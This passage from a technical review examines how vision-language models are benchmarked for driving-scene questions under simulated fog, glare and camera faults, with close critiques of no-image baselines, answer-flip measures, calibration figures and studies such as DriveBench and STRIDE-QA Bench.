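It also doubles the sampling error. On 500 questions, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a 4-point fall could easily be due to chance if the clear and foggy tests use different questions. Using the same questions in both conditions makes the comparison much more precise. If 40 answers go from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, the net fall is 4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5.

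Asking a question more than once also exposes guessing. Cai and colleagues rotated the order of the answer options and gave credit only if the model was right every time. On MMSI, GPT-5's score fell from 41.9% to 26.1%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano fell from 31.3% to 9.8%. For a yes-or-no spatial question, a test can ask both whether the cyclist is to the left of the van and whether the van is to the left of the cyclist, so that a model that always says "yes" gets one wrong.

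### The no-image baseline

The random-choice score is often too low a baseline, because the wording of a question can give away the answer, as it does in many size questions. Researchers can measure how well a model does without the picture by removing it or blacking it out and asking the same questions. This score is the no-image baseline. Saxena and colleagues subtract it from the clean score to get the visual gain. They then divide the drop in score under a corruption by the visual gain to get relative corruption error, the last measure in the table above (not the same as the 2018 measure of that name). A value of 100% means the corruption has wiped out the entire visual gain.

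The choice of floor can reverse a comparison. On MMBench, a test of general picture understanding, the worst of 133 corruption settings lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's score by 26.3 points. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder, university-level questions, the worst setting lowered it by only 7.4. But access to the image raised the score by 48.2 points on MMBench and by just 7.1 on MMMU-Pro, so the worst corruption removed about half of the benefit on the first test and all of it on the second. Picking the worst of 133 results exaggerates both drops, especially on MMMU-Pro, where there were only 532 questions. The ratio of drop to benefit also becomes unstable when the benefit is small. Averaged over all settings, the model's relative corruption error on MMMU-Pro was −6.8%, which would mean that corrupting the images helped slightly.

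The baseline depends on how the researcher removes the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 questions without their pictures, either leaving the picture out without comment or telling the model it was missing and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower on all three tests they tried when they told the model. They suggest that a model which behaves as if it can see a picture also picks up on hidden patterns in the questions. A blank image is a third option, but the model may describe it as a grey or foggy road. Good researchers report which method they used, and ideally use more than one.

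Asadi and colleagues also found that four leading models of late 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without images, averaged over six medical, academic and video tests. Ratios of raw scores like these overstate the problem because they include answers that were right by chance. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, a ratio of 63%. Correcting both scores for chance lowers the ratio to 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

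One remedy is to delete every question that any model answers correctly without its image. This works badly for driving tests made of yes-or-no questions, because guessing alone would remove almost all of them. If five models guess independently, at least one will be right on 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 96.9%, of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and four other models, and the rule flagged 86.2% of yes-or-no questions, fewer than independent guessing would produce. For two-choice questions, the no-image score is informative only when averaged over many questions.

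Scores without images vary widely across spatial tests. *Lost on Campus* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, without images, scored about the same as random choice or always giving the most common answer. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three recent open models kept nearly all of their score on three tasks without images, but lost up to 60 points on others. One of them, Gemma4-31B, got 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume that had a fixed layout. *HumanVQA* (2026), which is not about driving, ran a text-only control on GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, so the method is practical with current commercial models.

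### Which answers should change?

If fog comes in at the junction with the cyclist and the van, some answers should stay the same and others should change.

| Question | Clear | Fog | What a change of answer means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the cyclist to the left of the van? | Yes | Yes | An error |
| Should the driver turn on the headlights? | No | Yes | The right response |
| Is there a pedestrian with a stroller? | Yes | Yes, if still visible | An error, unless the fog hides the pedestrian |

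A model should change its answer in fog only when the correct answer changes. A test that counts all changed answers together can give the same figure to a perfect model and a poor one. Suppose two models answer 100 questions correctly in clear weather, and 30 of those questions need a new answer in fog. The first model changes exactly those 30 to the correct new answers and scores 100% in fog. The second changes 30 of the other 70 instead and scores 40%, although both models changed 30% of their answers.

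A model may also be using the image even when its answer stays the same after the image is altered. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) compares a model's action on a real driving frame with its action on a blank one. A test program that did use the pixels changed its action on only 8.3% of frames, because in most of them the sensible action was the same anyway. A statistical test still detected that its actions depended on the image. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models often gave the same answer while grey squares covered up to three quarters of the picture. Those unchanged answers were right 57.6% to 76.6% of the time, depending on the model, and the paper notes that the uncovered part may well have held enough evidence.

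A small net fall in accuracy, on the other hand, can hide many changed answers. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted pictures slightly and asked Qwen3-VL-2B the same multiple-choice questions again. The shift turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. These changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy score, even though many answers were unstable. For spatial questions under fog, the most useful figure is probably the share of originally correct answers that turn wrong, reported alongside the reverse change.

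The best evidence that a model uses an image is that its answer changes correctly when the image changes. Mirroring a road picture should swap "left" and "right" but leave "nearer" alone, so a model that passes both the mirror test and the fog test must be getting the position from the image. Another test is to delete an object. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a driving model names as the reason for its action, runs the model again, and compares the change in the planned path with the change when all the cameras go blank. The comparison gives a scale for how much the path should be expected to move for that model.

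### A test of whether models look at the road

Gangisetty and colleagues, in November 2026, combined several of these checks on 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no questions. The images come from two sources:

- **BDD100K**, a driving dataset with labels for weather and time of day. The team picked 108 images for a weather task (26 rainy, 16 foggy, 25 snowy, 17 at night and 24 on clear days) and 140 for a junctions task. It then made fog, rain and snow versions of the 24 clear scenes, which adds 72 images.
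- **nuScenes**, with 200 front-camera images from DriveLM, an existing set of driving questions and labels. The questions here ask whether things are to the left, to the right or ahead of the ego vehicle, what other road users will do, and how the driver should respond.

A program derives all the answers from the labels. Most of the weather questions concern what a driver should do or expect, such as whether to turn on the headlights or overtake. The team tested six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in four ways, without training them on the benchmark. It asked each question once with the picture and once with a blank in its place. It compared results on the clear scenes with results on their altered versions. It also rephrased each question twice without changing the meaning and wrote one negated version, and it asked the nuScenes questions.

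| Model | Weather task | Affirmation gap | Scene-change sensitivity | Negated questions | nuScenes, spatial only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | +29.5 | 13.4% | 36.6% | 48.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | +2.0 | 39.3% | 48.6% | 64.1% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | −42.0 | 28.1% | 43.2% | 66.4% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | −7.0 | 32.6% | 44.2% | 70.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | +18.4 | 27.9% | 52.2% | 69.6% |
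| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | −6.2 | 34.2% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

The affirmation gap is the accuracy on questions whose answer is yes minus the accuracy on questions whose answer is no. PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall score but different gaps. PaliGemma got 67.8% of the "yes" questions and 65.8% of the "no" questions right, while SmolVLM got 43.8% and 85.8%. Moondream's gap was +39.5 points on the junctions task, even larger than on the weather task.

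The gap between a model's accuracy on "yes" questions and on "no" questions can reflect a bias towards one answer, but it doesn't measure the model's ability. A model that answers "yes" at a fixed rate, whatever the question, gets two accuracies that add up to 100%. SmolVLM's add up to 129.6% and LLaVA-OV's to 156.0%, so both have some ability despite the bias. A gap can also arise without bias if the "yes" questions are harder, for instance because they involve small or distant pedestrians.

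Rephrasing had a limited effect on the weather task, where the models were 78.5% to 87.1% consistent. Negation was much harder. If a model ignored the word "not", its accuracy on the negated questions would be 100% minus its normal accuracy. For Moondream, that predicts 39.9%, close to the actual 36.6%. For LLaVA-OV, it predicts 21.7%, but the actual accuracy was 44.2%, so that model accounted for the negation some of the time. Qwen2.5-VL was nearly as accurate with negation as without it. These errors matter for a driving assistant, but they are probably mostly failures of language. People can also disagree about what "no" means in reply to "Is the cyclist not to the left of the van?"

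### What the results do and do not support

Gangisetty and colleagues conclude that the models rely strongly on language priors, which are expectations created by the question's wording. Comparing accuracy with and without the image would be the most direct evidence. The paper describes strong performance and confident driving advice without images, but its result tables give accuracies only with the image, so readers can't tell how much the image helped.

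Without those figures, the best available baseline is a model that always gives the same answer. The published accuracies imply that the answer to about 54% of the weather questions is "no", and most of the models score well above that. About 75% of the nuScenes answers are "no", so a model that always said "no" would beat five of the six models on the nuScenes part as a whole. Only Qwen2.5-VL, at 78.8%, did better.

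The other five may still have used the images. If we average accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" with accuracy on those whose answer is "no", a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. InternVL3 scored 70.2%, Qwen2.5-VL 69.7%, LLaVA-OV 68.7% and Moondream 53.3%. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL are about equal on this measure, although Qwen2.5-VL is nearly 7 points ahead on plain accuracy. But a model could score above 50% without using the images if some kinds of question usually have the answer "yes" and others usually "no".

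The purely spatial scores, 48.2% to 75.4%, are also hard to interpret because the paper does not give the balance of answers for those questions alone. They are higher than the scores on NuScenes-SpatialQA, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 54.6% on left and right. That does not show better spatial reasoning, because placing something relative to the ego vehicle, as these questions require, is easier than finding two captioned objects and comparing their positions. In the spatial failures the paper discusses, the models were wrong about whether an object was there, so the questions test detection as well as location.

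#### Scene-change sensitivity

Scene-change sensitivity (SCS) is the share of image pairs, alike except for weather, on which a model changes its answer:

SCS = (number of pairs with different answers) / (number of pairs)

The sensitivity formula ignores which answers are correct, so it counts a change from right to wrong the same as a change from wrong to right. Gangisetty and colleagues treat PaliGemma's 39.3% as the most consistent response to weather and Moondream's 13.4% as a sign of habitual answering. The Moondream result fits with its large affirmation gap and its score of 36.6% on clear scenes, where it kept recommending bad-weather precautions. But tossing a coin would give a sensitivity of about 50%, higher than any of the six models scored. PaliGemma was also more sensitive than LLaVA-OV but 11.6 points less accurate on the weather task. Judging whether 39.3% is too high or too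 low requires the share of questions whose correct answer changes, which the paper does not report.

Question wording also adds noise. Moondream was 80.0% consistent across paraphrases of the weather questions, so rewording a question may have changed its answers more often than fog did. On nuScenes, paraphrase consistency was only 55.3% to 61.1% across the six models. If spatial answers depend this much on phrasing, an unstable answer could easily look like an effect of the weather in a test with one wording per question.

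The fog and rain in the altered images come from physics-based simulation, but the snow comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that redraws the picture. It could remove a pedestrian, move a kerb or turn a parked car into a snowbank, and the original answers would then no longer apply. Gangisetty and colleagues state that the geometry stays fixed but describe no check of this. *AutoMT* (2025), which generates altered driving scenes to test self-driving software, used a VLM to check that each visual change matched the instruction. People also rated the realism of 118 generated scenes, including how well they matched the originals. A spatial test would need a stricter check, such as confirming that every object named in a question is still in the same place.

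The sensitivity figures also come from only 24 scenes, and asking more questions about the same street does little to show how a model would behave on other streets. InternVL3's overall sensitivity of 27.9% is lower than its figures for fog (30.9%), rain (31.5%) and snow (28.8%), so it cannot be an average of the three. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

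#### Unclear answers

The team's software looks for "yes" or "no" in each reply and excludes replies it cannot classify, which can inflate a model's score. If a model gives clear answers to 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 of them right, it scores 75%, even though it answered only 45% of all the questions correctly. The paper notes a high rate of unclear replies for Moondream on nuScenes.

Counting unclear replies as ordinary answers can also mislead. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* reports a model whose output seemed to depend strongly on the image until unreadable replies were excluded. Those made up 54 of 144 replies to blank frames but only 1 of 144 replies to real ones. It is safest to report unclear replies separately for each condition. The prompt matters too. Cai and colleagues' standard prompt tells models to pick the most plausible option and never refuse,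 which makes scores comparable but forces models to guess even when doubt is justified.

#### Weather and space, separately

The study's largest limitation for spatial robustness is that it never tests spatial questions in altered weather. It alters the weather only in the BDD100K scenes, while the questions about left, right and ahead use unaltered nuScenes images. The results therefore show that answers about driving often stay the same when the weather changes, and that small models make many mistakes about position, but not whether fog makes those mistakes worse. Adding fog to the 200 nuScenes images and repeating the same questions would test this with little extra work.

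The comparison of night and day needs similar care. All six models scored higher at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues attribute this to many precautions being appropriate at night, so a model that tends to say "yes" scores well. That explanation fits Moondream, which scored 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days, but it fits SmolVLM poorly, because SmolVLM leans heavily towards "no" and still scored 10 points higher at night. Darkness may just be easy to recognise, and there were only 17 night images.

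In a follow-up, the team asked four of the models to explain their answers on cases chosen from the failures. Many wrong answers came with general safety advice or with details that were not in the picture, such as a wet road. Because the cases were chosen from failures, they show how the models fail but not how often. Better explanations would not prove that a model had used the image, since Asadi and colleagues found that models describe missing images as fluently as real ones.

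All six models are small, and the study includes none of the strongest commercial models of late 2026. There seem to be no published results for those models on this test.

### Confidence and internal changes

An answer can stay correct while the model becomes much less sure of it. Wani and colleagues measure this with a margin, the difference in log-probability between the chosen answer and the next best one. If fog lowers the probability of "left" from 95% to 55%, the model still answers "left", but the margin shrinks from about 2.9 to 0.2 and a little more fog might change the answer.

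For a car, it is also important that confidence falls when accuracy does. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting answers into bins according to the model's stated confidence:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in the bin and *N* is the total number of answers. If the weak model from the start of this section is always 80% confident, its ECE is 22 points in clear weather and 26 in fog. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the same model gets 0.292 in clear weather and 0.316 in fog. It would get 0.25 in both if it always claimed 50% confidence.

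A model that guesses at random on two-choice questions and reports 50% confidence has a perfect ECE of zero, so good calibration is not evidence that a model uses the image. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% means that confidence doesn't help identify errors.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* reports that artificial glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 1,117 NuScenes-QA questions by nearly a third, from 42.1% to 29.5%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, which barely changed, from about 92% before the glare to 93% after.

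Some researchers measure how far a model's embedding of an image, the vector that represents it internally, moves when the image changes. This is an appealing shortcut because it needs no answer key. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026), a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, tests how well this movement predicts a change in a judgment about danger. It uses CLIP, which converts images and sentences into vectors that point in similar directions when the image and sentence match. CLIP is related to the VLMs discussed so far, but it does not write answers.

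Richards compared each picture with six hazardous descriptions, such as "a cyclist in the lane", and five safe ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score is the best match among the hazardous descriptions minus the best match among the safe ones, and a positive score counts as a hazard. For 2,000 BDD100K images, seven corruptions and five severities, the study recorded two quantities:

- **Embedding drift**, the distance between the vectors of the original and corrupted images.
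- **Margin drift**, the absolute change in the hazard score.

| Corruption | Rank correlation between the two drifts | Verdicts that flipped | Hazard to safe | Safe to hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Downsampling | 0.62 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 0.59 | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 0.55 | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.46 | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
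| Fog | 0.35 | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Occlusion | 0.27 | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |

Embedding drift predicts margin drift, the change in the hazard score, fairly well under JPEG compression but poorly under fog or when something blocks part of the picture. As long as the best-matching descriptions stay the same, the score depends only on the image vector's position along the line from the safe description to the hazardous one. Margin drift can then be at most *L* times the embedding drift, where *L* is the distance between the two descriptions' vectors. Richards put *L* at 0.70 to 1.10, but the largest changes in the data followed a slope of only about 0.05 to 0.07. A researcher who measured only embedding drift would therefore mostly be measuring movement irrelevant to the hazard decision.

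The direction of the flips, which an overall flip rate doesn't show, also matters because a missed hazard and a false alarm have different consequences on the road. Blur and darkness mostly changed answers from hazardous to safe, while occlusion mostly did the reverse and fog did both about equally.

However, Richards measured flips against CLIP's prediction on the clean image rather than the correct answer, so some flips may have corrected mistakes. The hazard score also contains almost no spatial information. "A cyclist in the lane" can match a picture with the cyclist on either side of the van, at 5 metres or at 50, so a perfectly stable score would not show that the model could still locate the cyclist.

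## What happens to answers when bad weather and camera faults are simulated?

Simulated fog, snow and camera faults usually lower VLMs' scores on driving questions by only a few points. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because some models do as well with no image on the best-known benchmark. On the spatial questions that researchers have corrupted so far, the models score so low in clear conditions that their scores can't fall much further.

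### DriveBench

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduced DriveBench in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* They picked 200 moments from DriveLM's nuScenes scenes. Each moment has six camera pictures, and the team made 15 damaged versions of every picture:

- **Weather and light:** brightness, darkness, fog, snow and rain. The fog is a layer of noise blended over the picture, and the rain is a pattern of blurred streaks.
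- **Objects on the lens:** water splashes and blurred patches.
- **Sensor failures:** a crashed camera or a lost frame, both of which turn pictures black, and distorted colour saturation.
- **Motion:** motion blur and zoom blur.
- **Transmission errors:** flipped bits, a reduced colour palette and heavy video compression.

With the originals, this gives 200 × 6 × 16 = 19,200 images. Only 1,261 of the benchmark's 20,498 questions are original, and the main results are based on those. The other 19,237 mention the corruption or ask about it.

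Most of the original questions in DriveBench concern motion or action. Two hundred multiple-choice perception questions ask whether an object is going ahead, turning left or turning right. Another 200 questions ask what the ego vehicle is doing, 600 ask what it should do, and 61 ask what it should watch for next. The remaining 200 ask for the important objects in the scene. No question type directly tests whether one object is to the left of another or how far away an object is, so DriveBench is useful mainly as a test of whether models use the image.

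The team tested GPT-4o, nine open general-purpose models and two models trained for driving. These are results for people and six of the models on the multiple-choice perception questions:

| | Clean | Average of 15 corruptions | Fog | Lost frame | No image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93.3% | 60.9% | 33.3% | 40.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 51.5% | 59.5% |
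| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 58.2% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 55.7% | 59.5% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.5% | 56.6% | 59.5% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 44.1% | 44.0% | 26.5% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

People lost about 32 points on average, so the corruptions do hide useful information. But the human test used only 15 moments per condition, so each answer is worth 6.7 points. Their 33.3% score in fog is 5 right answers out of 15, which is what guessing among three options would give.

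Most models' accuracy barely changed under simulated bad weather and camera faults, but that isn't necessarily a good sign. Xie and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" every time, which is correct for half of the questions. GPT-4o scored 59.0%, only 9 points above what a model would get by always giving that answer, so its accuracy had very little room to fall.

Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL2, by contrast, scored 23.5% without the image, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, probably because they often declined to answer, which counts as wrong. Declining would be the right response to a black picture, but because it lowers the score, a large drop without the image doesn't show how much a model was using the image before.

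### Why the answers survive without the picture

The answers in the source data are badly unbalanced. Xie and colleagues found that "going ahead" was the correct answer to 78.6% of DriveLM's questions about the ego vehicle's next movement. The answers to the perception questions are also unbalanced. A model trained on DriveLM scored 95.6% on them normally and 90.7% after the researchers set all its visual features to zero.

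DriveBench uses moments with a better balance of answers and leaves out cases that would confuse people at first glance, including some that showed a turn only through an indicator light or a partly hidden car. Removing these cases makes the test fairer, but they may also be the ones where close attention to the image matters most.

The wording of the questions gives away information too. DriveBench identifies an object by its camera and pixel position, as in "the object at (480, 520)". A model can guess from this that something near the middle of the front view is a car driving straight on. To test the effect, the team replaced the coordinates with a red box drawn on the picture and ran Qwen2-VL-7B again:

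| How the question identifies the object | Clean | Average of 15 corruptions | No image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates in the text | 59.0% | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| Red box in the picture | 56.0% | 52.9% | 50.0% |

Without coordinates or a picture, the model always answered "going ahead" and scored 50%. With the red box, it scored only 6 points higher on clean images, and the corruptions removed about half of that lead, though Xie and colleagues describe its performance as largely unchanged. With 200 questions, 6 points is 12 answers, so the estimate is rough.

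It is also hard to tell from a single image whether something is turning. When the team added two earlier frames, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 61.0% with images and 51.5% without, so the gain from images grew from 2.5 to 9.5 points.

GPT-3.5-turbo graded the open-ended answers using detailed scoring instructions. GPT-4o's answers about what to do next averaged 75.8 out of 100 with clean pictures, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with none. The grader rewards sensible-sounding advice. In one case, Qwen2-VL-72B had no picture and advised slowing down for what was "likely a pedestrian or a stationary object", which scored 77 although the correct action was to keep going. With the picture, it mistook a motorcycle for a stop sign and scored 43. In another case, the same answer scored 86 when the grader saw only the reference answer, 65 when it also saw the question, and 60 with a description of the object.

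### Do models notice the damage?

Xie and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they mentioned the corruption in the question, for example by saying that it was a snowy day. GPT-4o's accuracy on the perception questions fell for 14 of the 15 corruptions, by 4 to 14 points, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average. The replies showed more uncertainty, and some stated that the question could not be answered from the picture. This is arguably better behaviour, but multiple-choice scoring counts it as lower accuracy.

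In the second test, the models had to name the corruption. Oryx, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and Qwen2-VL-72B did best, each averaging about 52% across the five groups of corruptions. GPT-4o scored 40%. Weather was easier to identify, and Qwen2-VL-7B reached 77% on it. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 identified about 70% of the weather corruptions, yet it still answered "going ahead" to every perception question. A model that can recognise fog doesn't necessarily take it into account when answering other questions.

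The team then used this ability for a repair method, Robust Agentic Utilization (RAU). It works in three steps:

1. A VLM, here InternVL2, looks at the picture and names the corruption.
2. It picks the matching tool from a set of image-restoration networks, each trained on one type of corruption.
3. The restored picture goes to a conventional 3D object detector.

The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurately it describes them. On clean pictures, BEVFormer scores 51.7 and DETR3D 43.4.

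| Corruption | BEVFormer | BEVFormer with RAU | DETR3D | DETR3D with RAU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 41.7 | 42.8 | 41.8 | 41.1 |
| Darkness | 25.3 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| Fog | 40.6 | 41.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Snow | 16.9 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 39.4 |
| Motion blur | 22.9 | 28.4 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Reduced colours | 36.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 28.8 |

RAU raised the average by 4.8 points for BEVFormer and 3.4 for DETR3D, with nearly all of the gain coming from snow. Over the other five corruptions, BEVFormer gained about 1 point and DETR3D lost slightly. The restoration network had trained on the same kind of artificial snow, and removing a known noise pattern is much easier than recovering a kerb buried under real snow. Xie and colleagues suggest using RAU on images before they reach a VLM but did not test this, so there is no evidence yet that it improves spatial answers.

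### Corrupting the images behind spatial questions

The most relevant study, *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), covers four question sets, two of which are mainly spatial. STRIDE-QA Bench has questions about distances and headings in Tokyo traffic, and Open Spatial Reasoning (OSR) has 50 multiple-choice questions about three-dimensional layout in single pictures.

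The team tested five models of at most about 10 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general models. DriveFusionQA-4B is fine-tuned for driving questions, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5-10B is built to plan a car's path but can also answer questions. There were four corruptions, with the severity drawn at random for each image:

- **Glare** adds a bright spot at a random position. At distance *d* from its centre, a pixel of brightness *I* becomes *I* + 255*α* exp(−*d*²/2*r*²), up to a maximum of 255, with *α* from 1.0 to 1.5 and *r* from 150 to 300 pixels.
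- **Fog** replaces *I* with (1 − *α*)*I* + 255*αM*, where *M* is a smooth noise pattern between 0 and 1 and *α* runs from 0.4 to 0.8.
- **Motion blur** averages pixels along horizontal lines 15 to 34 pixels long.
- **Lens occlusion** heavily blurs two to four ellipses.

These are the STRIDE-QA Bench results, scored on distance and heading together:

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
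| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.1% | 15.9% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.1% | 12.1% | 14.6% | 16.7% | 12.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11.7% | 12.8% | 11.0% | 11.4% | 11.0% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 9.5% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 8.9% | 9.4% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 8.5% |

Accuracy fell in 15 of the 20 comparisons and rose in 5. The largest fall was 2.6 points and the largest rise 3.6. With 1,000 questions, a score of 18% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so most of these changes could be noise. Only Alpamayo got worse under all four corruptions. Lens occlusion reduced its correct answers by more than a quarter, although its losses look small in points.

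The other four models' clean scores are too low for the models to be called robust. If "15 metres" is right for a fifth of the distances and "straight ahead" for a third of the headings, a model that always gave both answers would score about 7%, close to the lowest scores in the table. The study includes no accuracy figures for the models without the image, which would have shown how much better they do than fixed answers like these.

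Many of the questions are probably also about the future, since the full set's 1,636 questions match the benchmark's 409 sequences at four points in time, three of them 1 to 3 seconds ahead. A model that can't predict where a car will be in clear weather won't do much worse in fog. A better test would corrupt the images for a model that starts with a high score. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Ishihara and colleagues trained on STRIDE-QA got 96.3% for the present moment, but there seems to be no published result for it under these corruptions.

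The OSR results are too noisy to show much. Qwen3.5-9B answered 21 of the 50 questions correctly with clean pictures, 25 with glare, 24 with fog, 19 with lens occlusion and 18 with motion blur. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, or 3 to 4 questions. Alpamayo's scores also appear to leave out some replies. Its 28.9% on clean pictures fits 13 correct out of 45 but no whole number out of 50, and its other scores fit totals of 44 to 47. The team treats OSR as supporting evidence only.

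#### Where corruption clearly hurts

Scores fell more on the NuScenes-QA questions, which ask whether objects are present, how many there are and how they compare, sometimes with a direction or relation included. Glare had the largest effect on three of the five models. It cut Qwen3.5-9B's score by nearly a third, Gemma4-E4B's from 38.0% to 29.8% and LLaVA-OneVision's from 44.5% to 37.2%. Alpamayo lost 4.9 points to glare and 6.4 to lens occlusion. DriveFusionQA improved slightly under every corruption.

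The glare formula helps explain this. With middle values for both settings, a mid-grey pixel turns pure white if it is within about 305 pixels of the glare's centre. If the whole spot is inside a 1600 by 900 picture, it erases about a fifth of the frame. Some objects in the questions must have vanished, so part of the drop is unavoidable for any model that has to answer. The fog is milder in this respect because it lowers contrast without completely removing outlines.

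On the fourth set, DrivingVQA, which comes from French driving theory tests, no corruption changed any model's score by more than 2.2 points. Those questions depend heavily on knowledge of driving, so the small changes are probably weak evidence of how well the models saw the corrupted images.

#### Confidence

A drop in accuracy would be less dangerous if the models' confidence also fell. On STRIDE-QA Bench, Qwen3.5-9B's expected calibration error was 53.1 points on clean images and 51.8 to 55.4 on corrupted ones. If the model was overconfident throughout, this implies an average confidence of 71% to 72% in every condition, far above its 18% success rate. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.433 on clean images, whereas always reporting 18% confidence would score about 0.15.

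The same calculation puts Gemma4-E4B at 73% to 75%, LLaVA-OneVision at 51% to 52%, and DriveFusionQA at 39% to 40%. The corruption had little effect on these models, but it lowered Alpamayo's average confidence from 66% to between 57% and 61%. This drop was in the right direction, although Alpamayo was still far too confident.

The team also reports AUROC, which measures how well an uncertainty score separates wrong answers from right ones. A result of 50% is no better than chance. The score used here accounts for how much the answer depends on the important parts of the image. Qwen3.5-9B got 51.1% on clean pictures and 43.9% in fog. LLaVA-OneVision got 33.6% on clean pictures, so its wrong answers tended to look more certain than its right ones. A system that asked for help when confidence was low would therefore ask at the wrong times.

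#### Making the model attend to the image

The study also tested Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), a method meant to improve the answers without retraining the models. VEA uses a model's attention, its internal weighting of different parts of the input, to find relevant image regions and emphasise them. Some other methods that avoid retraining instead alter decoding, the step in which a model picks its next word.

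| Change in STRIDE-QA Bench accuracy with VEA, in points | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +6.0 | +8.6 | +6.5 | +5.5 | +6.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +3.3 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | −1.1 | +0.8 | +1.6 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | −0.9 | −1.6 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | −4.1 | −3.0 | −1.7 | −2.0 | −1.3 |

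Qwen3.5-9B improves substantially with VEA, but the gains are nearly as large on clean pictures as on corrupted ones. VEA seems to make this model better at the task in general rather than more resistant to bad weather. Alpamayo's robustness gap disappeared because its clean score fell, leaving it at about 5.5% in every condition. The team says this happened because VEA adds no information about motion, which these questions need. That may be part of the reason, but Qwen3.5-9B improved on the same questions.

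VEA is also slow. On STRIDE-QA Bench it added about 1.3 seconds per question for Qwen3.5-9B and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA. A car at 50 km/h covers 18 metres in 1.3 seconds.

### The RoboSense challenge: 70.87% and 72.85%

*Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning* (Wu and Luo, 2025) reports 70.87% on clean data and 72.85% on corrupted data in the driving track of the RoboSense challenge. This seems to show that corruption makes no difference. Wu and Luo used Qwen2.5-VL-72B without training it. Their prompts explained the camera layout, included rules such as "objects in the rear cameras are always behind the ego vehicle", and added close-up crops of the objects.

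The two scores are not comparable. Wu and Luo describe the phases as having distinct datasets. The RoboSense Challenge repository lists 1,396 perception, prediction and planning questions for the clean phase and 2,349 for the corrupted phase. The corrupted phase also added questions about the type of corruption, and the entry scored 100% on those.

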